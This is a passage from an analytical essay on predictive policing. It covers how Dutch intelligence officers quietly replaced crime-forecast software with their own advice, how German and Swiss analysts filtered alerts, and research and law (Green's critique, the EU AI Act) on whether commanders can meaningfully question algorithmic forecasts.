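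At first, the officers passed every forecast on to the managers. The software showed one four-hour block and one type of crime at a time, so checking a week's forecasts for four types of crime meant choosing from a menu 168 times. The officers typed each result into a document, which listed about 28 time slots and 56 locations a week. Doing it well could take a day or two. They left nothing out because they feared dropping a forecast that might come true, and they assumed the managers knew what the forecasts were based on. The managers didn't know, and they found the lists too long. One manager, whom Waardenburg calls Rudy, said police were "quick to ignore" predictions that were too broad.

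The officers then tried to find out why particular squares turned red. One of them, Fred, explained that if a square was red because of past burglaries, police could patrol it, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, police might do better to warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists gave the officers a list of the variables, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for a given square.

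So the officers looked for explanations in police records. They wondered, for example, why the software so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home from work to a burgled house may know only that it happened between 08:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that the software counted such a burglary as happening at 08:00. That method would put ten of these burglaries in the block from 08:00 to 12:00, while spreading them evenly over the ten hours would put only four there. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

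The officers were better at learning what managers wanted. They printed out forecasts and asked police about the locks, street lighting and residents in the marked areas. Managers asked for short advice and encouraged the officers to name suspects. The officers cut the 28 time slots to five and the 56 locations to two. They dropped burglary forecasts when there had been no burglaries the week before, and they added likely explanations, such as old locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, without knowing whether these were related to the software's calculation.

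By this stage, the intelligence officers' judgement already mattered a great deal. They were choosing two locations from 56, which allows 1,540 possible pairs, and they didn't always choose the riskiest. Waardenburg and colleagues describe an intelligence officer, Louisa, deciding between two regular burglary hot spots and two that had never come up before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought police would get bored with the old ones.

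In the last stage, the officers stopped basing their advice on the software. The head of their department told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems", and several trusted the police databases more than the software. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for labelling and searching crime reports. It showed when past crimes had happened, using a weighted average of the reported time windows, and made no predictions. The officers identified problems themselves and sometimes checked afterwards whether the software's predictions matched.

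Waardenburg recorded one example of the times the software and the new tool produced for the same three types of crime. The last column totals the hours they had in common.

| Crime | Software | Officers' tool | Shared hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | Mon and Thu 12:00–16:00; Sun 00:00–04:00 | Tue 13:00–14:00; Thu 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00; Sun 00:00–01:00 | 1 |
| Car theft | Tue to Sun 00:00–04:00 | Mon 08:00–11:00; Tue 14:00–15:00; Wed 00:00–02:00, 14:00–15:00, 17:00–18:00 and 20:00–22:00 | 2 |
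| Public nuisance | Sat and Sun 00:00–04:00 | Thu and Fri 22:00–00:00 | 0 |

The tool marked 18 hours and the software 44, but they shared only three. If the tool's hours had fallen at random across the week, the overlap would have been about two hours. Some of the differences are small, since late Friday evening runs into early Saturday morning. But a manager who scheduled patrols by the tool would have covered car theft mostly in the daytime and evening, while the software marked the hours after midnight.

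The managers saw neither set of times. They got one slide with a short recommendation and no source, such as to test drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from managers, who in his view just needed "a clear recommendation". During the presentations, managers looked at their phones instead of the handouts, then usually sent police where the officers advised. The data scientists still believed the officers were passing on the forecasts.

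### Why nobody noticed

The managers found the software complex and foreign to police work, so they had handed it over to the intelligence officers. "You lost me at http," one manager told an intelligence officer. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to managers. So only the intelligence officers, who had replaced the forecasts with their own advice, saw both.

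Waardenburg traces the switch to the opacity of machine learning, which left the officers unable to explain the forecasts they were supposed to translate. The data scientists likewise claimed that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. But this software used logistic regression, so a programmer could have shown the three variables that added most to each square's score. That wouldn't have revealed what caused the burglaries, and overlapping variables would have made the numbers hard to interpret. Still, one intelligence officer, Wendy, said that a top three would have been "already something". The officers' ignorance therefore resulted partly from what the data scientists chose to display.

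The managers' preference for short advice also kept them from noticing the switch. A manager could compare a list of 56 locations with the map, even though the list is hard to use, but could not tell whether one sentence about drink-driving tests came from a model, a spreadsheet or a hunch.

Success made the managers less likely to ask questions. While the intelligence officers were still editing the forecasts, the station won a national award for the largest reduction in burglaries, a fall of 47 percent in a year. In internal messages, the managers credited the fall largely to the software. They invited the intelligence officers to their regular meetings and gave them about 20 minutes at the start to present their advice.

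Nobody had shown that the software caused the fall. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The award was for the largest fall, and chance usually contributes to extreme results like that. More than 90 Dutch stations were using the same software by the end of 2017, so it can't easily explain why this one did better than the others. Even if the advice helped, it left out most of the software's forecasts and included information the officers had added themselves. The managers' faith in the software gave the officers more influence while the officers were relying on it less.

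### What the managers were deferring to

The switch changed the source of the advice, but the same people kept presenting it and the managers kept following it. The managers' compliance therefore can't have depended on what the software predicted. They may still have complied because they believed an algorithm was involved, since nobody told them that it no longer was.

One manager said he expected the recommendations to have value because people who were "knowledgeable about CAS", the Crime Anticipation System, had thought about them. He trusted his colleagues' judgement because he thought they understood the software, so it is hard to separate his trust in them from trust in the software.

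Waardenburg and colleagues describe a briefing in June 2018 where this kind of trust ended an argument. The software had predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa had searched the police databases and added a suspect to the slide herself. Some officers objected that the man was a much "tougher guy" and that it was ridiculous to watch him just for nuisance. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The officers dropped the matter. The commander had dismissed their relevant knowledge of the suspect because of where the slide came from.

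The look of data-based advice probably impressed managers less than patrol officers, since the final slides in the management meetings contained no figures and the managers ignored the handouts. One patrol officer who had heard how many variables the software used said "that machine must really be a monster!" Another thought a neighbourhood officer's recommendations were subjective and trusted the data more, although intelligence officers had chosen what the data-based advice would include.

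These patrol officers were much more accepting than those in Philadelphia, who thought they knew better than the software. The Dutch advice may have been easier to accept because it came from colleagues and often included a suspect or local details.

The managers may also have followed the advice because they agreed with it. They had told the intelligence officers what kind of advice they would use, and the officers had adapted their advice accordingly. The software's lead developer had recommended this from the start, saying its output should be explained by "echoing what the police officers themselves say". Advice adapted to its audience will often match what the audience already believes, and Dutch officers in the survey experiment trusted advice more when it did. To tell agreement from deference, Waardenburg would have needed a record of where managers had planned to send patrols before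 they heard the advice.

Most likely, the managers deferred mainly to the intelligence department, which owed much of its standing to the software. Before the forecasts were introduced, its staff answered requests. By the end of the fieldwork, Wendy said the department had "a seat at the table".

### Was the officers' advice better or worse?

Nobody compared the officers' advice with the forecasts it replaced, so we don't know which was better. The officers used more sources than the software did, could take account of a recent arrest, and may have found a real fault in how the software timed burglaries. Their tool counted past crimes, much like a hot-spot map. There is only weak evidence that forecasting software predicts crime better than a good hot-spot map, so replacing the software may not have reduced accuracy much.

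Some of their habits probably did harm. Suppose a neighbourhood averages one burglary every two weeks. If burglaries happen independently, about 61 percent of weeks (exp(−0.5)) will have none. An officer who drops the forecast after every quiet week would drop it that often, even though the risk hadn't changed. Choosing new hot spots to keep police interested could also send patrols away from the places with the most crime.

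The most serious change the intelligence officers made was to add named suspects to the advice, although the software's designers had left out data about individuals to limit profiling. A patrol that would have driven through a neighbourhood might now look for a particular person there, and someone listening to the briefing could easily think the software had picked that person.

The station could have checked the advice with little effort. Each week, someone could have saved the software's top five time slots and two locations alongside the officers' choices, and later counted the crimes in each. With so few places, a clear answer about burglary might have taken years, but managers would at least have seen that there were two sets of advice.

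These findings come from detailed observation of one station, so they can't show how common such substitution is. At regional and national meetings towards the end of the fieldwork, intelligence officers from other stations also stressed the need to replace predictions, which suggests that the station wasn't unique. Waardenburg worked among the intelligence officers, did some of their tasks and showed newcomers how to use the software. She could therefore observe the substitution closely, but some of the evidence about how managers treated the officers' advice comes from the officers themselves, who had reason to stress their own influence.

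### Checking alerts in Germany and Switzerland

Egbert and Leese's *Criminal Futures* (2021) reports three years of fieldwork with police in Germany and Switzerland, where analysts also stood between the software and local commanders. Many of the departments used PRECOBS, which flags burglaries likely to lead to others nearby. Each morning, an operator ran the software and accepted or rejected each alert. The operator turned the accepted alerts into a one-page memo with a map, which went to a central planning unit and then to the local stations.

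The departments could have let the software send alerts automatically, but they didn't trust crime data enough. One operator gave the example of a burglary in which only a PlayStation was taken. The software treated it like any other burglary, while the operator suspected a relationship dispute or a drug problem and saw no reason to expect another burglary next door.

Some departments accepted about half of the alerts and others up to 80 percent. If an operator passes on ten of the software's 20 alerts and the station commander sends patrols to all ten, the commander has followed all of the operator's recommendations but only half of the software's. At the Dutch station, managers who sent patrols to both recommended locations would have covered two of the 56 locations the software identified, or about 4 percent, even before the officers stopped using its forecasts.

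A high acceptance rate can hide an operator's doubts. Several operators told Egbert and Leese that accepting a doubtful alert felt safer than having to justify a rejection if burglars struck again. A captain might follow a forecast because of a similar incentive, but here the incentive affects an operator the captain may never meet. A commander might take an alert more seriously because an operator had checked it, even though the operator had passed it on only to be safe.

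When operators did reject alerts, they often relied on a "gut feeling" that they found hard to put into words. Some departments tried to help them argue against alerts. One required the operator to discuss every decision with a colleague. Another used a checklist of questions, such as whether the burglar had entered the home or only the basement, whether the burglary could have been an inside job, and whether anyone had seen the offender.

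Staffing also affected which alerts analysts chose. One analyst had 20 active alerts, far more than the patrols could cover, and no criteria for choosing among them, so he picked some at random. A few experienced operators changed the software's settings to get fewer alerts. A station commander who saw only two alerts on the map therefore couldn't tell whether there had been few burglaries or there were too few patrol cars to cover more alerts.

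Operators also decided what an alert looked like. By default, the software drew a circle of 400 metres around the burglary, but an operator could redraw the area along streets or railway lines, choose which part of the map to show, and recommend patrol times. Some departments found that officers followed the map's coloured squares too closely, going to the red ones and neglecting the yellow and green. Officers also made fun of one map that included a river.

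Egbert and Leese draw on the sociologist Bruno Latour to argue that each new version of a forecast hides more of the choices behind it and makes the risk look more like a fact. The slide at the Dutch station is an extreme case. The German and Swiss memos usually kept more of the evidence, including the address and time of the original burglary, how the burglar got in and what was stolen, so a commander who doubted an alert could look up the case. A Dutch manager with one line of advice had to ask the intelligence officers.

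### Who answers for the advice?

The people who build and run police software also make choices that commanders don't see. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that data professionals in the Dutch police had real discretion and were aware of public values, but often didn't act on them responsibly. These staff used arguments to play down their responsibility or distance themselves from it.

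The data scientists in Waardenburg's study similarly decided how to time burglaries and which squares to colour, but left it to the intelligence officers to make sense of the results. Their lead developer eventually said "we let it go now", because the staff at police stations knew the details of crime best. The intelligence officers chose the places and suspects, but presented their choices to managers as advice. The managers made the final decision, but assumed that people who understood the software had thought it through.

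Discretion had moved out of sight at this station, as Brayne and Christin would expect. If police had wrongly stopped the man on Louisa's slide, the commander could have blamed the intelligence department, and the department could have replied that the commander was free to ignore its advice. The data scientists could truthfully have said that their software doesn't name anyone.

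## What helps a commander question a forecast?

A commander who gets one line of advice on a slide has little basis for questioning it. Police forces could explain why the software marked a place, show how well its past forecasts performed, or ask commanders to plan their patrols before they see the forecast. Researchers have tested explanations with police officers and analysts, but most of the evidence on the other two ideas comes from students and members of the public doing quite different tasks.

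### Explanations

In Selten's experiment, explanations made no significant difference to how far Dutch street officers trusted advice. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations on a decision closer to a captain's. They recruited 180 lay people and 12 retired Dutch officers, most of whom had held senior posts. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of the debate over European AI law. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes from police sources, chose a hot spot to patrol, saw which one the software recommended and made a final choice. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also got an explanation in text, pictures or both, giving the software's confidence, the weight of each factor and a similar past case.

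None of the explanations helped people follow the software when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Officers who got both text and pictures rated their trust at about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with about 41 for the other officers, but they didn't make better choices. With only 12 officers spread over four versions, even the difference in trust is weak evidence.

The test also gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers classed the software as trustworthy in four rounds and untrustworthy in four, but set it to be right in two of each, so even a perfect account of its strengths wouldn't have told anyone when to follow it. The notes were a better guide, as they were right in all four rounds where the officer supposedly knew the area well and in one of the other four. Someone who followed the notes in familiar areas and the software elsewhere would have got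 six of the eight rounds right, but the retired officers averaged four and the lay people three.

Twelve of the lay people said they accepted the software's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because working out whether the software was right took too much effort. A captain preparing for roll call might well do the same.

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a police team called SKALA forecasts burglaries in each residential quarter every week. Analysts at regional police agencies check the forecasts and pass them on. Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, gave four of these analysts a tool that answered ready-made questions, such as which factors mattered most in a given quarter. The analysts liked it but found its language too "scientific". Its answers referred to counts of offences within certain distances and periods.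 One analyst wanted to be told, for example, that burglars leave a quarter alone because people there can't afford expensive watches. Another wanted to know why the software had not marked an area, as would a captain worried about an unmarked street.

Police may therefore prefer explanations that describe the model less accurately. A story about watches is easy to check against experience, but a model that counts past burglaries doesn't contain such a story. The Dutch intelligence officers had guessed at similar explanations, such as old locks. Even the German tool explained a substitute model, because the researchers had no access to the real SKALA model. They trained the substitute on SKALA's past output, and in tests it found only between a quarter and a half of the risk areas.

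In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) draw on research at the Dutch police's AI lab and describe explanations as one of several influences on whether officers rely on software sensibly. Ideally, they write, an explanation gives an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. Cross-checking seems the most realistic aim for a captain, who can't audit a model but can look up last week's burglaries on a street.

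Six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency often cross-checked the software they used in a study by Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*. Their unit looks for serious sexual offences that the same person may have committed, and the software ranks past crimes by the probability that they share an offender with a new one. The analysts could open a table, made without AI, of what the offender did in each crime. They did so 279 times over 16 sessions, nearly always to compare a single crime with the new one. They also noticed that one of the software's charts showed wrong data, and the researchers had to discard it.

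So specialists will check software when the evidence is one click away. It is unknown whether checking made them more accurate, because the researchers measured how analysts used the tool, not how often they found the right crimes. The conditions also made checking easier than it would be on the job. Sessions usually lasted 75 to 120 minutes, with two researchers in the room, yet one analyst opened the table only once in each of the last two sessions. A captain with twenty boxes to check has far less time. Listing the latest crimes beside each box would help, much as the daily map updates did in Shreveport.

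### Scoring the forecast against a hot-spot map

Recent burglary records can show a captain that one box is out of date, but not whether the whole map predicts crime better than a cheaper one. To find that out, the department has to record how both maps perform. Each day it could save the software's boxes and the same number from a simple hot-spot map, then count the crimes in each set. The table gives invented results for boxes that no patrol visited.

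| Where the box appeared | Boxes | Boxes with a crime | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both maps | 3,000 | 45 | 1.5% |
| On the forecast only | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| On the hot-spot map only | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Out of 4,000 boxes each, the forecast had 53 hits and the hot-spot map had 52, so the software found one extra crime. A vendor could still promote the forecast by citing its 1.3 percent hit rate, which is 13 times the rate for random boxes.

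When patrols prevent crimes, they lower a map's measured hit rate, so the department would have to leave some boxes off the captain's map at random. Chicago's lottery hid boxes like this, but cars still spent about ten minutes a shift in the hidden ones, so a department would also need to record patrols there. Distinguishing a hit rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent takes about 4,700 unpatrolled boxes for each map. A district that held back four boxes a day from each map would need more than three years. Ten districts that pooled their results would need about four months, or longer if the same boxes kept coming up.

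The expected harm from hiding boxes is small, though a resident burgled in one could fairly ask why the police had stayed away. Patrols in PredPol's Los Angeles trial prevented an estimated one crime for every 1,000 minutes. If that estimate is right, taking 15 minutes a day from each of four boxes would lead to about one extra crime every 17 days, and fewer if the officers spent the time somewhere useful.

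We can mostly only guess how captains would react to such a scoreboard. The nearest evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), in which 175 students sorted images of invented tissue samples into healthy and diseased. A fictitious AI gave them advice that was always wrong for one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 cases. On those samples, students made mistakes 13 percent of the time if they had read that 20 percent of the advice was wrong, 20 percent if they had read that 80 percent of it was correct, and 29 percent if they had read neither. Only the difference between 13 and 29 percent was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

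The students who got no figures later made a fairly accurate guess of the AI's error rate, 22 percent, yet they had followed its mistakes more than the other students had. People can't work out which advice to doubt from an overall error rate. Separate scores for each type of crime and each part of the district would probably help a captain more.

The wording matters even more for crime forecasts. A burglary map with a 1 percent hit rate is literally "wrong 99 percent of the time," but a captain who read that might throw away a useful map. Calling the map in the table "thirteen times better than chance" would oversell it. Giving the hits per 1,000 boxes for both maps, 13 each in this case, would avoid both problems.

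Showing the two maps together every day may lead commanders to reject more good forecasts as well as bad ones. In the experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation followed its bad advice less often but also rejected more of its good advice. When people could choose whether to ask another person for an opinion, they sometimes avoided rejecting more good advice. A captain might do better with a button that brings up the hot-spot map than with both maps always on the screen.

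### Recording a plan first

In public offices, the software usually gives its answer first, and an official then confirms or changes it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tried the reverse order with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third.

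In the third case, where the AI's answer was wrong, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it first. But this advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. Only 43 percent of them ended up right, compared with 34 percent of the other group at the same step, a gap that chance could explain. In the other two cases, where the AI was correct, seeing its answer first helped. Of the people who did, 63 percent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged unaided.

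Other research on deciding before seeing a computer's advice is also mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites experiments in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and one that found no difference in accuracy. Any benefit may also be lost if the software then explains why its choice is better. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people chose first and then read such an explanation. They relied on the AI too much about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation without choosing first. *From Evidence to Decision* also describes a tool that makes no recommendation and instead lists evidence for and against whatever the user is considering. A captain could enter a street corner and see reasons for and against patrolling it.

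For police departments, the main benefit of having captains record a plan before seeing the forecast may be that the record shows where the two disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only disagreements can show whether a person relied on advice. The department could then pool the disagreements of many captains and compare the number of crimes in the map boxes the captains chose with the number in the boxes the forecast listed.

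Planning from scratch takes time, so a department could ask captains to do it on one random day a week. If a captain and the software disagreed about three boxes each time, the department would have about 150 disagreements a year from each captain. Captains would also get regular practice at planning without the software.

Requiring written reasons only for overrides can make commanders less likely to question a forecast. German and Swiss operators forwarded doubtful alerts partly because they would have had to justify rejecting them. Requiring a reason for either decision would reduce that pressure. In the earlier example, overriding a box took the captain ten minutes, so the alternative had to be about 1.7 percentage points better. If accepting the box took four minutes of writing, an override would take only six minutes more, and the alternative would have to be only 1 point better. But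 explaining all twenty boxes would take 80 minutes, and captains would soon paste the same sentence into every line. Requiring reasons for two randomly chosen boxes per shift would be more manageable.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All of this depends on a better-equipped captain being able to catch the software's mistakes, which Ben Green (2021) doubts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking the policies require, and the policies make bad tools look legitimate because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human takes the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the tool. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, that Green has also said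 overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case. A police chief would have to show that the forecasts beat a hot-spot map and that captains notice when a forecast is wrong. Green also sees a need to evaluate two ideas for improving oversight, which are having commanders decide before they see the forecast and having them write down their reasons for overriding it.

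Police leaders from New York, Chicago and Los Angeles had more faith in commanders. *Launching a Predictive Analytics Initiative*, a summary of their advice at a 2018 conference, says that police leaders should understand what goes into an algorithm and have "the freedom to reject illogical suggestions". Mehrotra and colleagues also want police to keep their discretion, because the retired officers combined the software's advice with professional knowledge. Those officers are weak evidence for discretion because they got only half the rounds right, and the crime analysts who spotted the faulty chart are better evidence for it.

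The two sides are partly talking about different mistakes. A captain may hear of an arrest long before any review at headquarters could take it into account. But only the department can find out whether the map predicts crime better than a count of last year's crimes. The police leaders seem to agree, since they also suggested testing a vendor's algorithm on local data and bringing in outside evaluators. The two sides disagree about whether a department that skips those tests should be allowed to use the software. Green would not allow it, and that seems the stronger position for a tool with so little evidence behind it.

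### The EU AI Act

European law relies on the kind of human oversight that Green criticises, though much of that law may not apply to crime maps. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

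Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular person. The European Commission took this view in its guidelines of February 2025. A system that then scored individuals using their neighbourhood's risk could still break the law. At the Dutch station, intelligence officers, not the software, added the suspects' names, so the ban probably wouldn't have covered that advice.

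The Act classes some other police systems as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing suspects, potential victims and evidence but doesn't mention forecasts about places, so the rule on automation bias may not cover a plain burglary map either. It's harder to tell whether the rule would cover a map built partly on where people on probation live, like Shreveport's.

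The high-risk duties have not taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list, the National Law Review reported that month. When they do apply, awareness of AI errors may not achieve much by itself. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI. Vicente and Matute also note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision.

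Britain, which plans a national crime map by 2030, is outside the Act. Its police forces don't have to follow the national standard for publishing how public bodies use algorithms, and they had published only two records by 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). For that study, 30 police officers, community representatives and academics rated uses of AI in small groups. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated predictions about individuals called them unacceptable.

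### What officers do when they get there

A captain who questions a forecast may still not have decided what officers should do in the area it marks. The law professor Elizabeth Joh called this the "handoff problem" at the 2024 National Academies workshop. The fuller account, the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), includes her example of an officer who concentrates on an area because earlier maps kept marking it, without an observation, a tip or a current forecast to go on.

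Nancy La Vigne described an alternative to patrols in Newark, New Jersey, where a map of gun violence led residents to ask why it clustered around bodegas, or corner shops. They interviewed owners and customers, the project put up street lights, and some violent crimes fell. La Vigne gave no comparison with similar streets, so the lights may not have caused the drop. But a street light does little harm if the forecast is wrong. Renée Cummings, a data ethicist, made the same point about cleaning up a park, and contrasted this with a forecast that leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. A captain therefore needs much better evidence for a forecast before ordering stops than before asking the city for street lights.

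Youngsub Lee, who led the review of 161 studies, told the workshop that the six strongest suggested it is important to match the response to the prediction. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles proposed that buyers and funders require a plan for acting on the predictions. Andrew Ferguson, another law professor, wanted departments to wait until someone has tested both the forecast and the response in the real world. These were the speakers' own views, not recommendations from the Academies.

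Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, proposed giving someone inside the department the job of asking whether a practice works, whether it is just and whether it does harm. That person could also run the scoreboard and choose which boxes to leave off the map, since a captain who knew which ones were missing might send a car there anyway.
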